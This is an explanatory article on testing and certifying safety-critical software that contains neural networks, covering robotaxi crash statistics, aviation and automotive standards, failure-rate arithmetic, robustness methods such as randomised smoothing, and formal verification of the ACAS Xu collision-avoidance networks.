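Cars running the same software have the same decision boundaries. They won't all make the same choice at the same place, because their camera angles, timing and surrounding traffic vary, but their judgement varies less than that of human drivers. A mistake that one human driver might make once can recur in every car that passes. Because the cars share software, a company can also correct thousands of them within two weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers.

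### Fewer crashes, stranger failures

Waymo's cars may still crash less often than people do. The company claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, figures that Potter repeats. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025), reported 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, but that figure rested on very few crashes. Such comparisons also have to adjust for underreporting, because police never record many minor human crashes, while Waymo has to report its own.

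Insurance claims offer a partly independent check. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compares claims for Waymo's cars with those expected for human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Human drivers would be expected to produce about 78 and 26 over the same distance. A count of two could easily change by chance, but even allowing for that, injury claims would probably be at least 70 percent lower than for human drivers.

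*A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), a study from outside the industry, compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The automated vehicles generally had lower odds of an accident, but their odds were about five times as high as those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk, and twice as high when turning. The data mix several companies and kinds of system, and they cover only crashes, not the miles driven in each condition, so they suggest where automation does worse but don't measure Waymo's risk.

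Robotaxis can have a low average crash rate and still fail in strange ways. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes and robotaxis have 18 over the same distance. Even if six of the 18 come from mistakes no person would make, the robotaxis are much safer overall. If those six doubled, the total would still be only 24. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that automated vehicles remain safer than human drivers but often can't understand context.

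However, crash rates are a poor guide to the closed-lane events. None of the 11 events in October and November caused a collision, so crash statistics leave them out, although each put a car where road workers might not expect traffic. The 2025 crash study compared driving on ordinary streets, so its result does not extend to freeways, where the cars travel faster and the November ban applies.

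## Testing and certification of safety-critical software

Waymo repaired its software after its cars had driven into closed lanes, but an aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator before its aircraft can carry passengers. Much of the evidence it submits concerns how the software behaves at its edges. These edges are fairly easy to find in hand-written software, because a programmer wrote every threshold into the code and an engineer specified its value beforehand.

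### Tests at and beyond each threshold

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Developers have to link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They also have to justify or delete any code that no requirement explains. Consider a braking rule with three conditions:

Brake if the car is moving AND (the camera score is above 0.5 OR the radar distance is below 10 metres).

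Programmers often make mistakes at thresholds, so testers choose inputs at each threshold and just to either side of it, a practice called boundary-value testing. For thresholds of 0.5 for scores and 10 metres for distances, if the computer stores scores to two decimal places and distances to one, they test scores of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 and distances of 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 metres. Only the test at 0.50 would reveal that a programmer had typed "0.5 or above" instead of "above 0.5". Tests at 0.1 and 0.9 would pass even if the threshold in the code were wrongly set to 0.7.

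Robustness tests use inputs that should never occur. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that engineers check how aviation software responds to equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data. For the braking rule, they might try a score of 1.7, a missing radar reading, or a reading that has stayed the same for a minute. They should also try "not a number", the value most computers store after dividing zero by zero. The comparison "above 0.5" is false for this value, so a fault in the camera program could keep the brakes off, as if the road were empty.

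### Coverage of a three-condition rule

DO-178C also requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise, and the requirement gets stricter as the consequences of a failure get worse. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough to show this for the braking rule.

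| Test | Car moving | Camera score above 0.5 | Radar below 10 m | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Brake |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Don't brake |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Don't brake |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the car is moving, tests 1 and 3 only in the camera score, and tests 3 and 4 only in the radar distance. Tests 1 and 3 alone would satisfy Level B, but they would pass even if the programmer forgot to check the radar distance.

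A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), compared with 2ⁿ tests for every combination. For 20 conditions, that means at least 21 tests instead of more than a million.

Coverage shows which code the tests have missed, but not whether the tested code is correct. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(moving AND camera) OR radar", a stationary car brakes whenever something is within 10 metres. The faulty code still passes all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it. Replacing test 2 with one that has a stationary car, a low camera score and an obstacle at 5 metres would expose the error without adding a test.

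None of these methods can find a mistake in the requirements themselves. The computers on Qantas Flight 72 followed their specification when they pitched the aircraft down.

### Full coverage of an untrained network

The braking rule takes as input a camera score that a network computes from an image. The threshold of 0.5 is written in a requirement, but no document specifies which images score exactly 0.5, so a tester can't look up an image that falls just outside "obstacle".

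Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, trace this problem to the task, because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. This is one reason developers train networks on examples. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot adequately replace a specification, because it covers only the cases it contains, while a specification can cover an unlimited number.

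Code coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network and almost useless. The network's program repeatedly multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. Processing a single photograph runs nearly every statement. It also normally produces both positive and negative numbers, so the only common decision, whether a number is negative, has both outcomes. Random weights would give an equally good score, because coverage measures only the code that processes the weights, and the weights contain what the network has learned.

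Testers could instead require each unit to be on in one test and off in another. But a few images might meet that requirement while covering only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of on and off units.

ISO 26262, the standard for hazards that malfunctions cause in road vehicles, lists 83 software methods. Salay and Czarnecki weighted the verification and testing methods by how strongly the standard recommends them, then estimated the share that still applies when one of two things is missing.

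| What is missing | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| A specification | 50% | 52% |
| An implementation that people can interpret | 26% | 97% |

A network that recognises pedestrians usually lacks both. The high figure for testing therefore depends on a specification that developers don't have.

### Declared conditions and data requirements

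A declared operational domain can partly replace a full specification. A developer might state that a car may drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. Testers then have a definite set of conditions to cover, and the software can block self-driving in all others.

The car then has to detect whether it is inside the domain. The National Academies point out that it may use satellite positioning to find the road and a camera to check for fog. If a learned component interprets the camera image, its errors also affect the decision about whether the car should be driving at all. New kinds of object can also appear inside the domain, so declaring a domain does not guarantee familiar inputs.

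Developers also need requirements for the data. For example, they might divide the domain into four levels of light, five kinds of weather, six kinds of road and eight kinds of obstacle. That makes 960 combinations, so 100 images of each would require 96,000 images. Counting the images in each combination can reveal gaps, such as having no images of horses in rain at dusk, but it can't show whether the images are varied enough or correctly labelled.

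A network may also learn the wrong thing from complete data. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Even a very large collection of images has gaps, so the safety argument depends on the assumption that the network responds sensibly to inputs in those gaps. Boundary-value testing does not need this assumption at a threshold, because it checks the nearest values on both sides.

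### How many failure-free hours are enough

With no complete specification to check against, developers can try to measure how often the system fails. Let the true failure rate be λ per hour, and let failures occur independently. The probability of no failures in t hours is then exp(−λt). To support a claim that the rate is below λ with 95 percent confidence, this probability must be at most 5 percent, which gives

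t ≥ −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

| Failure rate to support | Failure-free hours needed | One system running non-stop | 1,000 systems running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The last row is roughly the limit that regulators apply to catastrophic failures of airliner systems. A single failure during the test raises the required time from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. The A330 and A340 fleets had one known upset from the angle-of-attack flaw in 28 million flight hours, which by this calculation supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1.7 in 10 million hours.

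Certifiers of conventional software mostly avoid the problem by not claiming an error rate. According to Salay and Czarnecki, the reasoning behind ISO 26262 is that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level, without anyone measuring the error rate. That reasoning is harder to apply when half or more of the methods used to achieve that rigour no longer work.

The calculation also assumes that test conditions match real use and that the software does not change. But for systems that encounter new kinds of object, the National Academies recommend continuing to collect data and retrain. A retrained network may fail where the old one worked, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free hours restarts from zero.

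### Searching for the boundary by simulation

Most random tests cover easy cases, so some engineers use simulation to search for the edge directly. If a system switches from safe to unsafe at some point along a single scale, such as image brightness from 0 to 1, repeatedly halving the interval locates that point to within 0.001 in ten runs. Evenly spaced tests would require about 1,000 runs. Real systems have many such scales at once, and their safe regions have irregular shapes.

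*Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, describes how SYSAI, a tool developed at NASA, was used to test an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline using a camera on the wing, and a simple conventional controller turns the front wheel. SYSAI runs the aircraft in a flight simulator and fits a statistical model to the results. It then chooses the next test to give the model the most information, favouring conditions near the predicted edge of safety, and updates the model after each run.

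The developers had trained the network on images from 9 a.m. In clear simulated weather, the aircraft usually stayed within 40 feet of the centreline when it started between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. After 1 p.m. the success rate dropped sharply. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the shadow that the wing by then cast on the runway. Measuring code coverage could not have exposed the problem, because the same code ran in the morning and the afternoon.

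They also put a black square, 10 pixels across, on the image to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. In most positions it had little effect, but near the horizon or the front wheel it could make the aircraft stray much further from the centreline.

A search of this kind varies only the conditions someone chose, and it can miss a small unsafe region between tests. Its findings also depend on the simulator. The network here had learned from images produced by the same simulator, so the experiments provide little evidence of how it would handle a real runway. The results also need interpretation. In one failed run, the aircraft never left the start because its engine had run out of fuel.

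### Standards and guidance at the end of 2026

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in road vehicles, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as intended but cannot handle the situation. Developers have to identify conditions that could trigger such hazards, test the system under them and look for any they have missed. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI components, with requirements for the data, the safety argument and monitoring after release.

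UL 4600 applies to autonomous products more generally and centres on a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough. Developers must support each claim with evidence and reasoning, but the standard sets no maximum crash rate. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives guidance on AI in safety functions across industries. It contains no requirements, but its planned successor, the technical specification TS 22440, would include them.

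Aviation has fewer final rules for AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into levels. Level 1 assists people, Level 2 makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention. EASA's first proposed rules cover Levels 1 and 2 and supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. By September 2026, the public comment period had closed but EASA had not yet responded to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the rules to particular parts of aviation. It has also proposed a new issue of its guidance, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, and opened it for ten weeks of comments.

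EASA already applies its earlier guidance to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that the ordinary rules don't cover. The UK CAA has also drafted a special condition. Its *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* explains that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes are inadequate for learned systems.

The industry is writing its own standard, which the engineering society SAE International calls ARP6983 and the European standards body EUROCAE calls ED-324. According to The Air Current, the first version will cover only models that are trained by supervised learning and frozen, meaning that they stop learning before they enter service. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (August 2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. In late October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed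 a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

| Document | Scope | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles, hazards without a malfunction | Published 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles, AI components | Published December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Third edition, 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in any industry | Published 2024, guidance only |
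| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469 | In development in 2025 |
| EASA's first proposed rules | Aviation, Levels 1 and 2 | Proposed November 2025, awaiting responses to comments in September 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | Adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning | Proposed June 2026 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Aviation, frozen models from supervised learning | Draft in October 2026 |

### Ladkin's objection to TR 5469

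Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, doubts that TR 5469 describes AI components correctly. The report divides an AI component into a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. The algorithm is ordinary software, so engineers can largely check it with existing methods. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) compares this structure with the network in NASA's F-15, which kept learning in flight and operated inside the feedback loop without another program having to consult it. He concludes that the report's advice does not apply to such controllers.

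Ladkin calls the difference between a prediction and a control command irreconcilable. This seems too strong, since TR 5469 offers prediction only as an example of an output and he did not examine others. His point about learning inside the control loop is harder to answer. The report's description adequately fits a frozen network that scores camera images, but not a controller that rewrites its own parameters. Although TR 5469 is only guidance, Ladkin notes that courts may treat such documents as a profession's view of good practice, so a misleading description could matter outside engineering.

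Ladkin also says that using statistical evidence to evaluate safety software is controversial. For a network, however, there may be little other evidence. The National Academies say that formal methods cover only restricted kinds of change and do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing. They conclude that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, and call for research into new methods as well as designs that tolerate errors.

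### The case for certifying a freight train now

Some engineers think a sufficiently modest design could already pass certification. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) makes this case for freight trains with no staff on board. Driverless metros have run for decades, including one in Paris since 1998, but they run on closed tracks, whereas a freight train on an open line has to detect obstacles such as a car stuck on a crossing.

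Peleska and colleagues propose a train control design in which only the obstacle detector learns from data. Conventional software controls when the train slows down and resumes normal speed, and engineers can certify it under existing railway standards. The detector needs a separate safety argument under UL 4600 and ISO 21448. Peleska and colleagues calculate that three camera-based detection units can keep the rate of dangerous failures below 1 in 10 million hours. The train takes the safe action unless all three units classify the track as clear.

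Combining smaller claims about separate units avoids the need for 30 million hours of failure-free testing. Testing one unit on 3,000 independent obstacle images without a miss shows, with 95 percent confidence, that its miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, three units that fail independently would all miss the same obstacle once in a billion cases. If 1 percent of each unit's misses have a cause, such as fog, that affects all three units, the joint rate rises to about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

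The argument therefore depends heavily on independence, and there are reasons to doubt it. Networks with different designs make many of the same errors on the same images, and three cameras looking along one track are exposed to the same weather. Peleska and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of sensor, such as radar, to reduce the risk further. They also leave some values in the calculation open until experiments can supply them, so they are arguing for what a certifier could accept and do not report a certified train.

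One proposed method for testing each detector is meant to correct the weakness of code coverage. It divides all possible images into classes, based on an analysis of how the network's layers transform images. Statistical tests then sample these classes to estimate the chance of an error and an upper limit on it. Testers still have to know the right answer for every image they use.

Peleska and colleagues restrict their claim to trains travelling at up to 120 kilometres per hour, because nobody had published reliable failure rates for camera-based detection at higher speeds. They consider a convincing safety argument for driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now, but they expect to transfer their work to obstacle detection for aircraft that taxi, take off and land by themselves. A freight train or a taxiing aircraft can usually stop when its detectors give conflicting results,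 but an aircraft about to touch down cannot.

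## Limiting the slope and proving bounds

An obstacle detector that passes 3,000 tests may still miss an obstacle in an image that differs only slightly from a test image. To get guarantees about the inputs between the tests, engineers can either build or train a network so that its output changes slowly as the input changes, or prove that a finished network's output stays within limits for every input in some region.

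### A fixed limit on the slope

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' norms, so developers can limit the constant by limiting the norms. One method, weight projection, scales down a layer's weights during training whenever their norm exceeds a set limit. If a ReLU network has four layers of weights, each with a norm of at most 1.2, the network's constant is at most 1.2⁴, or about 2.1.

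A known limit on the slope gives every answer a guaranteed margin. Suppose the braking network's score changes by at most 2 for each unit of change in the image. An image with a score of 0.9 is 0.4 above the threshold of 0.5, so no change smaller than 0.2 can release the brakes.

The limit also restricts what the network can learn. If we measure change by the largest difference in any pixel value, the two closest house-number images with different labels were 0.094 apart. With a constant of 2, their scores can differ by at most 0.19. The network can still put them on opposite sides of the threshold, but only with low confidence, and training may produce a network that misclassifies some of these hard images but is more accurate on the rest. Because the product of the norms can be far above the true constant, limiting it may also rule out networks whose true constant is already small. Adversarial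 training also reduces accuracy, and it does not guarantee any margin.

### Penalties for abrupt actions

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning often switch rapidly back and forth between actions because their reward barely discourages it. Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS) adds two penalties to the training objective. The first grows with the difference between successive actions, and the second with the difference between the actions chosen in a state and in a nearby state, generated by adding a little random noise to the original state.

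A simplified rule shows how the first penalty affects responsiveness. Let b be the ideal braking command, a₀ the previous command and λ the weight of the penalty. If the controller chooses the command a that minimises (a − b)² + λ(a − a₀)², the best choice is

a = (b + λ·a₀) / (1 + λ)

| Penalty weight λ | Swing in braking when the ideal command alternates between 0 and 1 | Decisions needed to reach 90% braking when the ideal command rises to 1 and stays there |
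|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 33% | 4 |
| 4 | 11% | 11 |

With λ = 4, the flicker almost disappears. But at 30 metres per second, with 25 decisions per second, the car travels 13 metres before it reaches 90 percent braking. A trained policy can start braking earlier if the hazard is predictable, but not if a child runs out from behind a van.

A successor, Grad-CAPS, penalises changes in the rate at which the action changes. Turning a steering wheel steadily therefore incurs no penalty, while zigzagging is still heavily penalised. Grad-CAPS and its predecessor only reduce an average over the states that occur in training, so a policy can still change steeply around a state that rarely occurs. In tasks that need a jump in the action, such as steering around a tree, a strong penalty on differences between neighbouring states can make the policy steer towards the trunk.

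### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing guarantees a margin for almost any classifier, however steep it is. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, pA the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the second most common. The voted answer stays the same for any change to the image whose length is less than

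R = (s/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ. It equals 1.28 for pA = 0.9 and −1.28 for pB = 0.1. With s = 0.25, the radius R is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

The formula works because noise blurs every boundary. If the image moves by a distance d, the noisy copies before and after the move still overlap heavily. For any network, the move can lower Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most d/s and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most d/s. This means Φ⁻¹(pA) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s even if the network itself has jumps. Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB) cannot meet until 2d/s equals the original gap, at d = R.

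More noise does not always give a larger radius, because the network also has to recognise the noisy copies. If doubling s to 0.5 lowers pA to 0.7 and raises pB to 0.3, the radius shrinks to 0.26. Voting also takes time, because the program can only estimate pA by running the network on many noisy copies. If all 1,000 copies get the same answer, pA is at least 0.993 with 99.9 percent confidence. At 25 frames per second, testing 1,000 copies of each frame requires 25,000 runs of the network every second.

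The radius is also smaller than it sounds, because it measures the length of a change across all pixel values together, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. If the change is spread evenly, a radius of 0.32 allows each value to move by about 0.0008, a fifth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The black square that imitated dirt on the lens in the runway simulations was 10 pixels across. On a mid-grey background in such an image, that square would be a change of length 8.7, or 27 times the radius, so the guarantee is valid but does not cover a mark of that size, such as an insect on the lens.

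### Proving a property for a whole region

Formal verification starts from a finished network and a property, which consists of a region of inputs and a limit that the output must respect everywhere in it. We can use the steep braking controller made of two ReLU units as an example:

b(s) = 50·ReLU(s − 0.49) − 50·ReLU(s − 0.51)

The property to prove might be that the command stays between 0 and 1 for every score from 0.48 to 0.52. A verification program checks this by passing the whole range through the network at once, because testing even a million separate scores would not prove it.

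The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each unit. The first unit's input lies between −0.01 and 0.03, so its output lies between 0 and 0.03. The second unit's output lies between 0 and 0.01. The command is therefore at least −50 × 0.01 = −0.5 and at most 50 × 0.03 = 1.5. These bounds are correct but too wide, because no single score gives both the first unit its highest output and the second unit its lowest, which a command of 1.5 would require.

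A better method uses the fact that both units depend on the same score. It encloses each ReLU's bent graph between two straight lines and adds the lines instead of the extremes. The exact answer requires splitting into cases according to whether each unit is on or off. The second unit can't be on without the first, so there are three cases, one for each straight piece of the function. The command stays between 0 and 1 in all three.

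| Method | Bounds on the braking command |
|---|---|
| Lowest and highest value of each unit | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Straight-line bounds, with the best choice of lines | −0.125 to 1.125 |
| Splitting into cases | 0 to 1 |

Only the last method proves the property. But a network with n units that could each be on or off has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

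Reluplex, their solver, postpones the splitting. It searches for an input that violates the property, and lets units break the ReLU rule temporarily while it adjusts their values. It splits a unit into two cases only after correcting it five times. Each split also tightens the bounds on other units, and the researchers often found that after they split about 10 percent of the units, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the rest. A violating input gives developers a concrete example of the error. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the property holds.

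### What current tools can handle

An annual competition compares verification tools on standard problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ranked tools and 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to compute straight-line bounds, and splits cases where those bounds are too loose. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the next round, held in Lisbon, which again compared the tools' speed and the size of the problems they could solve.

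The networks in the 2025 problems ranged from controllers with 300 ReLU units to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. If a property allows only slight changes to a few pixels, nearly every unit may stay fixed as on or off, whereas a solver can fail on a small network if the property covers a wide range of inputs. For larger networks and inputs, one competitor, NNV, also offers a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

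The proofs also depend on the solvers being correct. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Reluplex calculated with rounded numbers to save time, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on rounding error did not guarantee a sound result.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test case for these tools is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

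The system's designers calculated the advisories in advance and stored them in five tables, one for each possible previous advisory. Each table covers about 90 million combinations of the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading, both speeds, and the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically. For each combination, the table lists the expected penalty for every advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest. The tables take up several gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 networks to predict the penalties. Each network has 300 ReLU units, and together they need less than 3 megabytes.

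Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of these prototype networks. For two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead, they proved that none of the 42 networks checked would advise "clear of conflict". The solver ran out of time before establishing whether one network ever advised a strong turn when the vertical separation was large. Another check found an input on which a network disagreed with the table, and the researchers said that retraining would fix the discrepancy.

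They also measured how far the inputs could change before the advisory changed. For one encounter, proving that the advisory stayed the same took six seconds when each scaled input could change by up to 0.01, but about four hours when it could change by up to 0.1.

### Errors at the boundaries between advisories

Proving a few properties of a network does not show that it matches the table everywhere. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the original tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of the states where the table advised "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of those where it required a manoeuvre.

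An average would hide this difference. If nine in ten states were clear of conflict, a network that matched 98 percent of those and 60 percent of the others would be 94 percent accurate overall.

The errors are concentrated at the boundaries between advisories because the costs of two advisories are equal there. Suppose the gap between the two costs grows by 1 for every 100 feet from the boundary. If the network's estimate of the gap is off by 2 in the wrong direction, it gives the wrong advisory up to 200 feet from the boundary. With a boundary on each side, errors of this size affect 4 percent of the width of a region 10,000 feet wide and 40 percent of a region 1,000 feet wide. Clear-of-conflict regions are large and uniform, while the regions that require a manoeuvre are narrower and more complicated, so a larger share of their states lies close to a boundary.

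The paper does not specify whether each network was tested only on states with the vertical timing it was trained for. If not, some of the counted mismatches came from using the wrong network. A mismatch also isn't necessarily dangerous. A weak left turn instead of a strong one may still avoid the intruder, whereas a right turn might not.

### Compressing the table exactly

Boniol and colleagues propose replacing the networks with binary decision diagrams, which reproduce the tables without error. They write each state as 30 bits. A diagram tests one bit at a time, branching on 0 or 1, until it reaches an advisory. When two branches lead to identical sets of further tests, the diagram stores those tests once and both branches share them.

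This saves space because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. To preserve that pattern, the researchers number the values so that consecutive ones differ in only one bit. Putting the questions in a better order also reduced one diagram from about 902,000 nodes to 484,000.

| Representation | Memory for one previous advisory | Average time on a desktop computer | Agreement with the table |
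|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | 123 microseconds | Complete |
| Nine networks | 0.5 MB | 1.6 microseconds | 57–70% of manoeuvre states in the networks tested |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | 0.45 microseconds | Complete |

The memory comparison favours the diagrams because they store only the best advisory, while the table stores the cost of every advisory. Boniol and colleagues estimate that 94 megabytes would be a fairer figure for the table. Designers could also keep the networks and use the table where the networks are unreliable, but that takes at least 65 megabytes.

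Because the diagrams discard the costs, they work only for one intruder at a time. When several are nearby, ACAS Xu combines the costs for all of them before choosing an advisory. For a single intruder, an exact copy of the table seems clearly better than the networks. But this approach needs a complete table to copy, and nobody has a table of the correct answer for every camera image.

### Whether the property is the right one

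Boniol and colleagues also used the diagrams to check the Reluplex properties on the tables themselves. Four of the ten failed for at least one table. Some of the conflict with the earlier proofs may come from differences in what was checked. Two of the four originally concerned the costs, which the diagrams don't store, and Katz and colleagues had checked the other two on only one network each. But every violation that Boniol and colleagues found is a real entry in the reference tables, so either the tables or the properties are wrong in those states. The researchers leave open which.

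Katz and colleagues had met a similar problem. One property required that the "clear of conflict" advisory never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. The property failed on 35 networks, and they later accepted this behaviour because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

Proving that the system commands a turn when an intruder is ahead doesn't prove that the turn prevents a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They worked backwards from near collisions, one second at a time, to see whether the aircraft could have started out of range of each other. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Their program usually took less than a minute to find a starting point from which the original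 networks led to a near collision.

In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, directly behind the aircraft, but as network inputs they are at opposite ends of the range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. Limiting the network's slope would not necessarily have helped, because the jump was in its input. Giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle instead would remove the jump.

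Random simulation rarely found near collisions. In 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude, an average of 17 ended in one. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07.

Bak and Tran proved that a version of the system that rounded its measurements to a grid was safe for part of the speed range, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, under the same ideal assumptions. The proof checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found a near collision when the aircraft used the original networks.

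### Certified copies of predictive controllers

Networks can also replace controllers that are too slow to run on small computers. In model predictive control, a computer plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem, carries out the first step and then plans again. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) train a network to copy such a controller and aim to guarantee the network's safety before it is used.

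They first choose the largest error ε that the network may make and design the original controller to tolerate disturbances of that size. They then train the network on a dense set of states. Suppose its error at every training state is at most ε₀. If the current state is a distance d from a training state, the error there is at most

ε₀ + (L₁ + L₂)·d

where L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the original controller and the network. The error therefore stays within ε if every state has a training state within (ε − ε₀)/(L₁ + L₂).

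In a simulated chemical reactor with four measured concentrations, ε was 0.05 and ε₀ was 0.01. The researchers estimated L₁ at 3.15 and used weight projection to keep L₂ below 3.5. The required distance was 0.04/6.65, or about 0.006, and covering the permitted states took 6.4 million training examples. Halving the distance would take about 16 times as many examples, because the state has four dimensions. The network was about 35 times faster than the original controller, and its largest error in 16,000 test decisions was below 0.001.

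Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the original controller's Lipschitz constant from small changes at 10,000 states, whereas the network's constant has a proven upper bound. The guarantee could therefore fail if the controller is steeper somewhere between those states. The controller may also jump where a different constraint starts to limit its plan, so the theorem requires a nearby training state on the same smooth piece of the controller. A dense grid alone does not ensure this.

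Tolerating the network's error also makes the controller more cautious. In a second simulation, of a drone moving up and down, the safety allowance near the end of the planning horizon shrank the usable altitude range by about 31 percent and the velocity range by about 37 percent.

Mestres and colleagues design the original controller to vary smoothly, without jumps, and always satisfy its safety constraints. It minimises a function that rises without limit as an action approaches a constraint. An ordinary network that copies this controller may violate the constraints. The researchers can prevent this by building the constraints into the network, but then they can no longer guarantee that it is smooth.

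### New obstacles after the proof

A proof about a robot's whole path usually assumes a fixed set of obstacles. One common form is a barrier certificate, a function that is zero or negative at every permitted starting state and positive at every unsafe one. If no controller action can raise the function above zero, the robot never reaches an unsafe state. A crate left in a corridor adds unsafe states where the function may be negative, so the proof no longer applies.

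In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) repair the certificate only around the new obstacle. Their program draws a box around the obstacle and first tries to adjust the certificate without changing the controller. If that fails, it adjusts both, and as a last resort it retrains both inside the box. It then checks that the robot can safely enter and leave the box.

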